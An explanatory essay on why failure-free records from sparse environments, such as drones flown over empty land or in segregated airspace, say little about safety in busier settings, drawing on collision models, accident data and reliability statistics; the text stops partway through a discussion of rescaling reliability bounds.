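# How low-density environments hide rare-event failures in autonomous systems

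## The question and the terms it needs

An unmanned aircraft, or drone, has no one on board and is flown by a remote pilot or its own software. US federal regulations, in the eCFR, define it by the lack of any possibility of "direct human intervention from within or on the aircraft". Suppose a drone has flown for thousands of hours over empty ranchland without an accident, and its operator now wants to fly it over a suburb. It is unclear how well its record over ranchland predicts its safety there. The same doubt applies to any autonomous system that engineers first try out somewhere quiet, including driverless taxis and AI agents (systems built on an AI model that take a series of actions with tools, under little supervision).

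Amazon's delivery drone, the MK30, comes fairly close to the imagined case. Amazon says the drone flew 1,070 hours on more than 6,300 flights, or about ten minutes a flight. It flew first on a tether, then inside a cage, and finally in the open air at a test range in Pendleton, a small town in eastern Oregon, where the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) monitored the tests. The FAA approved customer deliveries in October 2024, and the drone began making them in places like Tolleson, a city on the western edge of Phoenix.

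### Hours and encounters

Density is the number of other objects, such as aircraft, vehicles, people and obstacles, per unit of the space where a system operates. The ranch might have one tractor and a power line in ten square kilometres, while the suburb has houses, trees, hobby drones and occasionally a police helicopter. An encounter occurs when another object comes close enough that the system must act correctly to avoid harm, for example when the helicopter crosses the drone's path at the same height.

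Engineers who design collision-avoidance equipment work from statistical models of encounters. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) says these models describe how aircraft behave, and how their relative positions change, while they are close together. In that paper's scheme, collision avoidance is the third and last layer of protection, used only after advance planning and routine separation have both failed. A drone may therefore carry avoidance software for years and seldom need it.

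Exposure is how often a system has met the conditions that could make it fail. People often estimate it from hours or miles, which can be poor substitutes. In *Towards a general theory of the relationship between exposure and risk* (2014), the road-safety researcher Rune Elvik calls vehicle-kilometres "a black box", since one cannot tell from the total what happened along any one of them. Elvik would instead count events, such as passing an oncoming car, changing lanes, or reaching a junction in the same second as someone else. Each event is then a trial, like a coin toss, and risk is the share of trials that end in an accident. The ranch drone may have flown thousands of hours with only a handful of trials at meeting another aircraft, or none.

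The operational profile is the mix of situations a system meets in use and how often each occurs. A hundred hours over the ranch might include two hundred landings, ten gusty afternoons and one crop-duster. A hundred hours over the suburb might include the same landings and gusts, plus forty washing lines and a dozen hobby drones.

A latent failure mode is a way a system can fail that nothing has yet triggered. Amazon's MK30 delivery drone had one that could not occur in dry air. It involved the drone's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) reports that during tests in Oregon in December 2024, the lidar on two of the drones registered rain as the ground, and the drones shut down their propellers more than 200 feet up.

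The US military calls an accident a mishap, and the Air Force grades mishaps from A down to E. Air Combat Command's *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations* defines a Class A mishap as one that causes a death or permanent total disability, destroys an aircraft, or does at least $2.5 million of damage. If a large military drone flies into a desert hillside, the crash is a Class A mishap even if nobody lives nearby.

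Mid-air collisions are "inherently rare events" (*A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, 2020), so safety analysts also count near misses to get more data. The FAA recognises a near mid-air collision when two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other, or when a pilot or crew member reports a collision hazard. *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023) takes a stricter definition from the European agency EUROCONTROL, which requires less than 500 feet horizontally and less than 100 feet vertically. Those distances go back to a 1969 FAA study of some 4,500 near misses, for which pilots had estimated the gaps themselves. Two small drones that pass 400 feet apart are in much less danger than two airliners would be, and the 2023 paper warns that these limits can overstate the risk between small drones.

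Authorities reserve segregated airspace for particular users and keep other traffic out. In Britain, drones that fly beyond their pilot's sight have mostly done so in temporary danger areas, a type of segregated airspace. *Airspace Policy Concept* (2023), from the CAA, the UK's aviation regulator, gives three reasons: other pilots are unlikely to spot a small drone in time to avoid it, drones cannot yet show that they notice and avoid traffic as well as a pilot would, and the rules of the air do not yet accommodate them. To avoid traffic without relying on a pilot's eyes, drones would use detect and avoid, which is equipment or software that finds other aircraft and steers clear of them. For example, a drone might pick up a light aircraft's position signal and descend out of its way.

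As of April 2023, British drones had to stay in segregated airspace partly because nobody had shown that detect and avoid was good enough. While they stayed there, they met few of the aircraft that would have tested it. The CAA proposed to solve this problem in stages, using intermediate kinds of airspace where drones and other traffic mix under management.

### How an empty place hides a failure

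A weakness in an autonomous system can stay hidden because the event that would trigger it never happens. On 1 October 2025 two Amazon MK30 delivery drones flew into a construction crane in Tolleson. The crane had reached the site at 5:30 that morning and was standing by 8:00. The first drone struck it at 9:49, and the second struck while the crane operator was still looking into the first collision, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. Amazon said after an internal review that neither the drones nor their supporting technology was at fault, as AvBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane* reports, while DroneXL suspects either the drones' obstacle avoidance or the planning before the flight. A weakness in either could go unnoticed for years over ranchland, where cranes seldom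 go up in the course of a morning.

In other cases the failure happens but the system hits nothing. A drone with a faulty altimeter might fly 200 feet above its assigned height through empty air and return safely. This error produces no near miss because no other aircraft is nearby. In crowded airspace, the same error could produce one, and US statistics grade near misses by severity. In the federal table *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard*, the gravest cases are those in which chance, rather than anything the pilot did, kept two aircraft apart.

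A failure can also happen without anyone recording it. The FAA leaves it to the pilot or crew to decide whether a near mid-air collision occurred and, if so, to start the report, but a drone has no crew on board to see one. Even reported crashes can stay out of public view. OPB's *Amazon drone deliveries nearly ready for prime time* (2022) describes how reporters had to request federal incident reports to learn that the Pendleton range had seen ten reportable drone crashes since 2018, nearly all of them Amazon's. A hard landing in the sagebrush that breaks nothing expensive may not be reported at all.

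The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An operator who logs every departure from the planned height will catch a bad altimeter over the ranch as easily as anywhere else, and stricter reporting rules will get hard landings reported. Neither measure will show how the drone responds to a crane if it has never flown near one.

### Failures that need a neighbour

A density-dependent failure can occur or do harm only when something else is nearby. The crane strikes were density-dependent, as a failure to give way to a helicopter would be. A density-independent failure, such as an engine stopping or a battery dying, can occur in empty space. Hours of flight over empty land test engines and batteries well, so the worry about sparse settings is mainly about density-dependent failures.

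Sorting real accidents this way takes some care. An engine can stop anywhere, but the falling drone injures someone only if someone is underneath, so a count of injuries would make engine failures look density-dependent. A count of lost aircraft avoids this problem, and the military's Class A grade includes lost aircraft. Weather also complicates the sorting, because the lidar fault required rain but no neighbour. A dry test site would have hidden it, just as an empty one hides a poor response to cranes.

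Testers can also add objects and traffic to a test range. At Pendleton in February 2025, Amazon's testers deliberately put a cart in the delivery area and flew a second drone above the hovering MK30. The flight ended in a collision, according to the *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents. The testers found this density-dependent failure in rural Oregon because they had arranged the encounter.

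### A hypothesis that could turn out false

The hypothesis is that moving a system to a busier setting should increase its density-dependent failures per hour but not its density-independent ones.

If the ranch drone moves to the suburb and its collisions and near misses per hour stay the same, the hypothesis is wrong for that drone, perhaps because its detect-and-avoid system works. If engine failures rise along with collisions, something besides density has probably changed, such as the weather, the maintenance, or the number of people on the ground who notice and report crashes. Density-independent failures, such as engine failures, therefore serve as a control group. Without them, researchers can't separate the effect of density from the effects of other changes that come with the move.

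The "per hour" in that wording matters because the accident rate can rise by one measure and fall by another. Elvik draws on a Norwegian model in which accidents between vehicles grow slightly faster than traffic, so the rate per passing vehicle rises slightly. Encounters grow much faster than accidents (the collision formula explains why), so the rate per encounter falls. Elvik attributes this fall to learning through practice. In one study that Elvik cites, drivers aged 26 to 40 who covered about 1,300 kilometres a year had 72.4 accidents per million kilometres, while those who covered about 25,500 had 5.8. Practice may not fully explain that difference, because people who drive little may do more of their driving in towns.

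A drone does not gain skill this way unless its software learns in service or its engineers change it. Elvik's definition of exposure includes a demand on the road user's attention, which Elvik allows may change if fully automated driving arrives. An unaltered drone should therefore show a steeper rise per hour than human drivers do. An operator who fixes the software after every incident may make the rise less steep, so anyone reading the record later needs to know which software was in use during which hours.

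### The case for the quiet place

The rival view is that a sparse setting may simply be safer, and that a good record there is accurate for that setting. A drone can't hit a helicopter if it never comes near one. If the ranch drone stays over the ranch, its operator can fairly cite the record, and how the drone would behave above a suburb doesn't matter. Regulators act on this view whenever they segregate airspace, deliberately keeping traffic sparse because that protects people whether or not the drone is good at avoiding collisions.

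Much of this is compatible with the hypothesis. Someone can believe that the empty range is safe and also that its record reveals little about the suburb. The two views differ on how well the record applies elsewhere and on whether the range will stay empty. On the second point, la Cour-Harbo and Schiøler (2019) note in *Probability of Low-Altitude Midair Collision Between General Aviation and Unmanned Aircraft* that drones usually fly below 500 feet to stay separated from crewed aircraft, but light aircraft sometimes fly that low too. New obstacles can also appear, such as the Tolleson crane, which had been standing for about two hours.

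### The big sky

Pilots know an everyday form of the problem as the big sky theory, which holds that two aircraft flying at random will rarely meet because the air is vast and aircraft are small. Before radar, many pilots more or less relied on it. Plane & Pilot's *The Big Sky Theory Of Traffic Avoidance* does the arithmetic for an estimated 15,000 aircraft aloft at once. If they were spread evenly below 18,000 feet, each would have well over 100,000 cubic kilometres of air.

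The magazine calls the theory "true, in places". Small aircraft mostly fly over land and near people rather than spreading out evenly, and by the magazine's figures their busiest band of altitude is only about 4,000 feet thick. About 95% of people live on a tenth of the land, which is some 3% of the Earth's surface. Confining the same aircraft to that band above that land would make the air about 125 times as crowded. The US has between 10 and 20 mid-air collisions in a typical year, and around half happen in airport traffic patterns, the circuits aircraft fly around a runway before landing.

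On 16 October 2025, a United Airlines Boeing 737 with 112 people aboard hit an unmanned weather balloon at 36,000 feet over Utah. Glass sprayed the cockpit and cut the captain's arm, but the aircraft landed safely. The balloon had floated between 35,800 and 36,200 feet for the previous hour, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. Because 36,000 feet is one of the set levels at which airliners cruise, the balloon had been in a thin, relatively busy layer of a mostly empty sky.

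Its operator, WindBorne, had made more than 4,000 launches by then and was still working on software to steer its balloons away from aircraft, according to WindBorne's *UA1093* (2025). WindBorne's *Frequently Asked Questions* described a collision as unlikely and argued that a balloon of about 2.4 pounds would break up harmlessly if one happened. Thousands of launches without a collision were decent evidence that collisions were unlikely, but no evidence that they would be harmless, because a launch tests that only when the balloon hits something. After the one launch that ended in a collision, the company called the damage "unacceptable".

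After the collision, WindBorne cut the time its balloons spend at airliner heights and switched on automatic avoidance. *Our Balloons* now reports one impact in more than 11,000 launches. The lack of impacts since the collision could reflect fewer aircraft near the balloons, better avoidance or luck, and the launch count is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Evidence that can begin to separate them comes from the mathematics of encounters, the statistical limits on what failure-free records can show, and accident records for military and civil drones. The rest comes from simulations, staged encounters, robotaxi fleets in city traffic, and tests of AI agents.

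## How the number of encounters grows with density

The standard formula for how often aircraft meet comes from physics, where it predicts how often gas molecules collide. It assumes that aircraft move at random without reacting to one another, and accounts for collision avoidance only at the end. Lum and Waggoner derive it for a drone that shares airspace with other traffic in *A Risk Based Paradigm and Model for Unmanned Aerial Systems*.

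### The gas model, step by step

We first assume that every other aircraft is stationary and that each aircraft, including the drone, is roughly a disc when seen from the front. Two aircraft collide if their centres pass within the sum of their radii, so the drone hits any aircraft whose centre lies inside a tube of that combined radius around the drone's path. The cross-section of the tube is the collision area. Each hour the tube lengthens by the distance the drone flies, so the volume swept per hour is the collision area times the drone's speed. The expected number of collisions per hour is that volume times the number of aircraft per cubic kilometre.

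The other aircraft also move, so the relevant speed is the speed of approach. Lum and Waggoner deliberately overstate the risk somewhat by adding the two speeds, as if every meeting were head-on. In their simulation, the square root of the sum of the squared speeds gave a closer estimate in most cases.

The last step is avoidance. A collision happens only if the drone fails to avoid the other aircraft and the other aircraft fails to avoid the drone, so the full formula is:

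collisions per hour = density × collision area × relative speed × chance the drone fails to avoid × chance the other aircraft fails to avoid

Multiplying the two chances assumes that the failures are independent. That is doubtful in some conditions, since haze that hides a drone from a pilot may also blind the drone's camera.

The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. The ranch drone flies at 100 km/h, and the light aircraft it might meet fly at 200 km/h, for a relative speed of 300 km/h. They collide if their centres pass within 5 metres, which makes the collision area about 79 square metres and the swept volume about 0.024 cubic kilometres an hour. There is one aircraft per 10,000 cubic kilometres of air over the ranch, and twenty times as many over the suburb. The drone fails to avoid one aircraft in five, and the pilots, who can hardly see the drone, fail to avoid it nine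 times in ten.

| | Over the ranch | Over the suburb |
|---|---|---|
| Passes within 500 feet per 1,000 hours, if nobody avoids | 2 | 44 |
| Hours per collision, if nobody avoids | 424,000 | 21,000 |
| Hours per collision, with avoidance | 2.4 million | 118,000 |
| Hours per collision, if the drone's avoidance is broken | 472,000 | 24,000 |

The near misses in the top row come from the same formula with a wider tube. Endoh (1982), whose MIT thesis generalized the gas model, points out that one can enlarge each aircraft to fill the airspace it should have to itself and count overlaps the same way. A tube 500 feet in radius has about 930 times the cross-section of one 5 metres in radius.

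Density enters the formula once, so the risk to a single drone rises in direct proportion to it. If traffic is twenty times as dense, the drone will have twenty times as many collisions per hour, provided that avoidance works equally well in both places. As the bottom row of the table shows, a drone whose avoidance software does nothing would still fly over the ranch for about 472,000 hours, on average, before it hit anything. An operator whose drone has flown 5,000 hours there without a collision therefore has almost no way to tell whether its avoidance software works.

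### Why a fleet's collisions grow with the square of its size

If the traffic consists of other drones in the same fleet, each of *N* drones can hit any of the *N* − 1 others, which makes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten drones make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. Doubling the fleet in the same airspace therefore roughly quadruples its collisions. Since the fleet also flies twice the hours, collisions per flight hour only double, as they would for a single drone in air twice as crowded.

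The same count of pairs explains why encounters between vehicles grow much faster than accidents in the Norwegian road model that Elvik uses. Encounters grow this fast only if the added vehicles share the same space as the existing ones. If an operator doubles its fleet by opening an identical service in another city, density doesn't change and total collisions only double.

### A check against American light aircraft

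Lum and Waggoner tested the fleet formula on US general aviation, which is mostly private and other non-airline flying, for the years 1969 to 1978. They assumed that each year's flight hours were spread evenly around the clock, which put about 3,500 aircraft in the air at any moment, and that those aircraft were spread evenly over the country up to 10,000 feet. They modeled each aircraft as a Kitfox, a small two-seater, but doubled its frontal area and speed to represent larger and faster aircraft. With no avoidance, the formula predicted an average of 40.6 collisions a year, compared with an actual average of 28.7.

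Lum and Waggoner call this accuracy surprising and conclude that pilots avoided an imminent collision only about 14% of the time. But the close match depends a good deal on the inputs. Doubling both the area and the speed quadruples the prediction. The formula also multiplies *N* by *N* − 1 without halving, so it counts every pair twice. Correcting that alone would lower the prediction to 20.3 a year, below the real figure, and also using the more realistic relative speed would lower it to about 14. The model gets the order of magnitude right, which is all they need from it, but the 14% is not a reliable measure of pilots' skill.

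A fairer test of the square law is how collisions changed as traffic grew, because the assumed size and speed stay the same from year to year and so cancel out. Splitting their ten years in half gives:

| | 1969–73 | 1974–78 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight hours | 133.8 million | 169.8 million | +27% |
| Predicted collisions | 156 | 251 | +61% |
| Actual collisions | 130 | 157 | +21% |

Actual collisions grew about as fast as flying did, and nowhere near as fast as its square.

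One explanation is that pilots and controllers got better at avoiding collisions. For the square law to hold, the chance that a potential collision happened would have had to fall by about a quarter between the two halves, which is not implausible over five years. The other explanation is that the airspace people used did not become 27% more crowded. If much of the new flying took place at new airfields or at quieter times of day, each pilot would have met about as many other aircraft per hour as before, and collisions would have grown in line with hours flown, as in the second city.

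Chance also affects the counts. If collisions are independent random events, a count of 130 followed by one of 157 is compatible (at the usual 95% level) with anything from an underlying fall of 4% to a rise of 52%. Growth of 27%, in line with hours, is well within that range. Growth of 61%, as expected from a square law with unchanging avoidance, is just outside it, so the figures are mild evidence against that combination. More collisions would have narrowed the range but would not have settled which explanation is right, because a collision count depends on both how many encounters took place and how often people failed to avoid a collision, and nobody counted the encounters.

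In later years, the number of collisions varied widely even when total hours were the same. In Lum and Waggoner's second table, American general aviation flew 25.5 million hours in each of 1997, 1998 and 2002, and had 28, 37 and 10 collisions respectively. The drop from 37 to 10 is too large to be due to chance, so either avoidance or where people flew must have changed, or both.

Australian records support the same conclusion. ATSB's *Review of Midair Collisions Involving General Aviation Aircraft in Australia* (2004), from the country's transport accident investigator, covers 1961 to 2003. Annual flying hours after 1990 were about 70% higher than the average before 1981, yet collision accidents per 100,000 hours fell from 0.074 to 0.048. The fall could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the rise that a simple gas model predicts. A change in procedure may be part of the reason. Around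 1980, the main light-aircraft airports stopped sending all aircraft around the same side of the field and began running separate circuits in opposite directions on parallel runways. The ATSB found that many of the earlier collisions at those airports would probably not have happened under the new arrangement.

### Aircraft do not fly like gas molecules

The main objection to this, as to the big sky theory, is that traffic gathers at airports and along routes instead of spreading out at random. Of the 37 Australian collisions in 43 years, 29 happened in or near an airport circuit, and six more involved pilots who were deliberately flying close together. Only the other two resemble a chance meeting in open sky, and one of those was between crop-sprayers at about 50 feet. At least eleven of the 37 happened on final approach, where every aircraft has to fly nearly the same line.

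The roughly correct total in the American comparison may be partly due to two errors cancelling out. A model that spreads aircraft evenly leaves out the collisions caused by crowding at airports, and a model without avoidance adds collisions that pilots in fact prevent.

The errors don't cancel for airliners. Lum and Waggoner say their model does not approximate collisions among airliners, which are far rarer than it would predict. Airliners carry equipment that warns of nearby aircraft, spend most of their time under air traffic control, and mostly fly simple routes at set altitudes. The densest traffic often gets the most protection of this kind. Informa Markets' *The U.S. system of flight separation* counts 23 mid-air collisions in the United States between May 2015 and April 2018. Most happened in rural or suburban places, and none happened in the 50 busy urban areas it considers.

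Controllers do not entirely cancel the effect of traffic. *Airport congestion and near-midair collisions* (1991) compared 143 American airports and found that reported near misses rose with traffic, even though busier regions generally had more controllers. This is compatible with the collision figures if most of the extra encounters are resolved only after they have become near misses. A busy place can therefore have a good collision record because people there work hard to prevent collisions, so its record is a poor guide to how a newcomer without the same equipment would fare.

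### What simulations did about it

Sunil, Þórđarson and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing the Effect of Traffic Scenario Properties on Conflict Count Models*, measured how inaccurate the gas model becomes when traffic is not random. They simulated hundreds of thousands of flights through airspace 400 nautical miles square, with no aircraft taking avoiding action, at densities up to about three times the highest recorded in the upper airspace over the Netherlands in 2017. They counted conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to pass within 5 nautical miles and 1,000 feet of each other in the next five minutes.

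When the traffic was evenly spread, the formula was right to within about 2%. When the aircraft crowded into a hot spot in the middle of the airspace, there were 1.7 times as many conflicts as the formula predicted, and in a tighter hot spot 2.1 times as many. Bunching at favoured altitudes raised conflicts to between 1.4 and 1.6 times the prediction. Flying in roughly the same direction cut conflicts by about a fifth, because aircraft on similar headings close on each other slowly. Varying the speeds while keeping the same average made almost no difference.

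In every case, conflicts still grew with the number of pairs. Only the multiplier was wrong, and Sunil and colleagues could largely correct it by calculating density separately for each part of the airspace and then adding up the parts. The square law therefore holds even with hot spots, as long as the pattern of traffic stays the same while the traffic grows. Their simulation kept the pattern fixed, but in real traffic it may change, and we don't know whether it did in the American figures from the 1970s.

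Hot spots in the real sky can be much sharper than the simulated ones. Weibel and Hansman (2005), in *Safety Considerations for Operation of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, applied the gas model to one day of FAA radar tracks from January 2004. They assumed that a drone drifted slowly at random while airliners flew past it, each with the frontal area of a Boeing 757, and that no aircraft took evasive action. They first averaged the risk over blocks of air from the ground to 50,000 feet, but rejected the result because it combined busy layers with empty ones.

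At a finer scale, they found around one collision per 100,000 hours for a drone on an airway at one of the main cruising altitudes, compared with one in several million hours for a drone away from both the airways and those altitudes. The two positions might be only a few miles apart horizontally and a few hundred feet apart vertically. On an airway at 37,000 feet, the rate was about 4 per 100,000 hours, which gives a rough estimate of the risk in the busy layer where WindBorne's balloon had been floating.

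Weibel and Hansman found that risk varied little with altitude below about 5,000 feet in the crowded north-eastern United States, probably because aircraft there are climbing, descending and turning towards airports. Most small drones fly at these altitudes. Radar coverage is also worst there, and the data left out many light aircraft, so the real risk would have been higher than they calculated.

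### Estimates for drones at low altitude

la Cour-Harbo and Schiøler made an estimate for the air below 100 metres in Denmark. They split the problem into the chance that a drone and a crewed aircraft cross the same point on the map, the chance that they are at the same height when they do, and the chance that the crewed aircraft is flying so low in the first place. They then added up nine kinds of aircraft, from light aeroplanes to parachutes. For a small drone that takes no precautions, the answer was about one collision per million flight hours.

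Most of that risk comes from hot-air balloons. Denmark had 75 of them on its register, against 700 light aeroplanes, and the average balloon flew a fifth as many hours as the average aeroplane. But balloons were thought to spend a tenth of their flying time below 100 metres, and aeroplanes a thousandth. By these figures, balloons spend about 150 hours a year at drone height and aeroplanes about 70. Balloons are also much larger, which makes them easier to hit. Counting registered aircraft or total flying hours would have wrongly suggested that aeroplanes were the greater risk.

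The estimate relies on flying hours and low-flying percentages that two Danish aviation inspectors supplied from experience and nobody checked. La Cour-Harbo and Schiøler aimed only to get within a factor of ten of the truth. They estimated around one collision per ten million hours for two other drones, because one stayed on the ground when balloons were likely to be up and the other used radar, but they call the numbers they assumed for such precautions "pure speculation". They also say it is a weakness that they assumed traffic is spread evenly across the country.

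Pilko, Ferraro and Scanlan (2023), in *Quantifying Specific Operation Airborne Collision Risk through Monte Carlo Simulation*, used recorded flights instead of assuming that aircraft are evenly spread. They studied a possible medical delivery route from Portsmouth to Newport, on the Isle of Wight, flown at 1,000 feet. They used a year of position signals to work out where, how high and at what hour aircraft tended to fly, then simulated a drone flying through millions of random arrangements of traffic that matched this pattern. Only about a fifth of British light aircraft carry equipment that sends these signals, so they multiplied the traffic by nearly five.

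If nobody took avoiding action, the simulation gave one collision per 260 flight hours at two in the afternoon, the busiest hour, and one per 125,000 hours at seven in the morning on the same route. An operator who built up a record on early flights would learn very little about the risk of collision in the afternoon.

The direction of the difference between the two is more reliable than its exact size, a ratio of about 475. The traffic densities quoted for the two times differ only about a hundredfold, which in a gas model should produce about a hundredfold difference in collisions, and the paper's density figures do not all agree with each other. Pilko and colleagues also made the afternoon figure a deliberate worst case by applying the density of the busiest spot on the route to all of it. Australian light aircraft had one collision per 1.3 million hours between 1991 and 2003. Even allowing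 for busier skies over southern England, most of the gap between that rate and the afternoon figure must come from collision avoidance and conservative assumptions in the model.

Engineers now mostly fit encounter models to recorded flights instead of assuming random traffic, and they preserve the correlations between variables, such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster (*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025). These models can only be as accurate as the recordings, and recorded drone traffic is still fairly scarce.

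### A first collision in orbit

Even at low density, objects can eventually collide. On 10 February 2009, a working communications satellite, Iridium 33, and a dead Russian satellite, Kosmos 2251, collided 789 km above Siberia at 11.7 km a second. One forecast had predicted that they would miss each other by 584 metres. Satellites had hit debris before, but this was the first collision at such speed between two intact satellites in more than fifty years of spaceflight.

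In 2007 John Campbell of Iridium said that the company was receiving 400 warnings a week of objects due to pass within 5 km of one of its satellites, and put the chance of a collision at one in 50 million for each pass. At that rate Iridium could expect a collision about once every 2,400 years, but its first came less than two years later. The gas model suggests that the estimate was too low, though extraordinary bad luck is also possible. If the passes are spread evenly over a disc 5 km in radius, a one-in-50-million chance implies a target only 70 centimetres in radius, which is too small for two satellites that together weighed a tonne and a half. A target 3 metres in radius would mean a collision about every 130 years. Iridium could not have discovered the mistake from its collision-free years up to 2007, because a decade without a collision was likely on either figure.

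## What a record without failures can show

A clean record can rule out a high failure rate but not a low one. A short calculation shows roughly where the limit lies.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system goes through *n* independent trials and has the same chance *p* of failing each one. It gets through one trial with chance 1 − *p*, and through all of them with chance (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any value of *p* that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't reject is the upper bound, which solves

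(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*, a result called the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%, and after 3,000 hours without a failure, it is one failure per 1,000 hours.

For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.6. Engineers therefore need nearly 500,000 failure-free hours to claim with that confidence that a system fails no more than once per 100,000 hours, as *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains. One failure per 100,000 hours is the lowest reliability that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recognises for critical hardware.

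According to Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, "95% confidence" here means that if the true rate were worse than the bound, a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time. The probability that the true rate is within the bound need not be 95%, because it also depends on how good the system was likely to be before testing.

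The rule assumes that the software and the conditions stay the same and that someone notices every failure. It also assumes that trials are independent. If a drone's only three encounters were with the same crop-duster on its way home, they count as fewer than three trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) addresses this problem. In its example about self-driving cars, a few failures can, surprisingly, eventually let confidence in a bound approach certainty. This is probably because scattered failures are evidence that the tests are not all repeating one another.

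### Hours or encounters

The bound depends on what counts as a trial. Suppose a drone has flown 3,000 hours without a failure, in airspace so quiet that it met only three other aircraft. If each hour is a trial, the bound is one failure per 1,000 hours. If each encounter is a trial, *n* is only 3, and the shortcut 3/*n* doesn't work because *p* is not small. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. A drone that failed to avoid 63% of the aircraft it met would still have a one-in-twenty chance of a clean record after three encounters.

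While the drone stays where it is, a failure chance as high as 63% per encounter makes little difference, because one encounter per 1,000 hours still means an average of less than one failure per 1,000 hours. If the operator moves the drone somewhere with an encounter every 10 hours, it will have 100 encounters per 1,000 hours, and the same bound allows about 63 failures. The hourly bound from the record was 1 failure per 1,000 hours, but it no longer applies because it depended on how rare encounters were in the original location.

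The record is even weaker evidence if nobody counted the encounters. If a drone meets an average of three aircraft in 3,000 hours, it has a 5% chance of meeting none in that time. A drone that failed at every encounter would therefore have a 5% chance of a clean record, so the upper bound on the drone's chance of failing per encounter is practically 100%.

To show that the drone fails at most once per 1,000 hours in the busy place, the operator needs to show that it fails in at most 1% of encounters, which takes about 300 encounters without a failure. Collecting them would take 3,000 hours in the busy place and 300,000 in the quiet one.

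The same arithmetic also supports keeping the drone in the quiet place. Suppose the target is one failure per 100,000 hours. In the quiet place, a drone that fails in 1% of its encounters meets that target, and 300 encounters without a failure are enough to show it. In the busy place, the drone must fail in no more than 0.01% of its encounters, which takes 30,000 encounters without a failure to show. Testers who can arrange encounters instead of waiting for them therefore need a hundredth as many to qualify the drone for the quiet place.

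It isn't always obvious what to count as a failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. A safe outcome after braking does not prove that the car needed to brake, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't. They would log each decision with the software version and the conditions, such as a junction with traffic lights in dry daylight. Salako and Muhammad show that a cruder log, which records a failure but not whether the monitor missed a danger or raised a false alarm, can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use it cautiously.

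### The limits of testing

Two papers from 1993 argue that testing alone cannot show that the most critical systems meet the failure rates people expect of them. For airliners, the usual requirement was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

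In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that fails on average once in a billion ten-hour missions. To see a single failure, testers would on average have to run one copy for 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years.

Testers might instead fix bugs as they find them and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six experimental programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

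Another hope was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, then two fail together only about three times in a trillion. But it would take far too long to check that the failures are independent. Suppose each version fails once per 10,000 hours and two fail together once per 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failures, and engineers who assumed independence would claim a failure rate over 300 times lower than the real one. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so they tend to make every version fail at once.

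Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a different method. If an observer who knows almost nothing about a system sees it run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). The drone with 3,000 failure-free hours thus has an even chance of another 3,000 and a one-in-eleven chance of another 30,000. The observer would have to see a billion failure-free hours before the system had an even chance of another billion. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running, so latent failure modes can be very common even in heavily used software.

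Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing now allows far longer simulated tests, so the doubt shifts to whether the simulator and the pass-or-fail checks are correct. They also say they never set a fixed numerical limit, because what testers can show varies from system to system.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that seldom have to act but are quick to test. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could cover the billion-mission target in 1.3 years. They thought hardly any real-time systems fitted that description. A drone's avoidance manoeuvres are rare enough, but testing one realistically probably takes much longer than a tenth of a second.

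Littlewood and Strigini suggested arranging a system's surroundings so that its software does not need to be extremely reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines, for example, assessors could never assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed other protection as well. Segregated airspace similarly reduces how reliable a drone's software needs to be, because it keeps other aircraft away.

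### Carrying a bound to a new place

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test software in one environment and predict its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure the stress an environment puts on software. In 2002 Bishop proposed a partial solution in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*.

Bishop considers a program whose testers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure. The most dangerous faults are those that cause failures at an intermediate rate, because testers soon catch the ones that cause frequent failures, and those that almost never cause one do little harm, though they will probably remain. If a fault has chance λ of causing a failure on each test, the chance that it goes undetected for *T* tests and then causes a failure on the next is λ(1 − λ)ᵀ. That chance is greatest when λ is 1/(*T* + 1), and it never exceeds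 1/(*eT*), where *e* is about 2.718. If the program began with *N* faults, its chance of failing the next test is therefore below *N*/(*eT*). With 10 faults and 10,000 tests, this bound is about 1 in 2,700.

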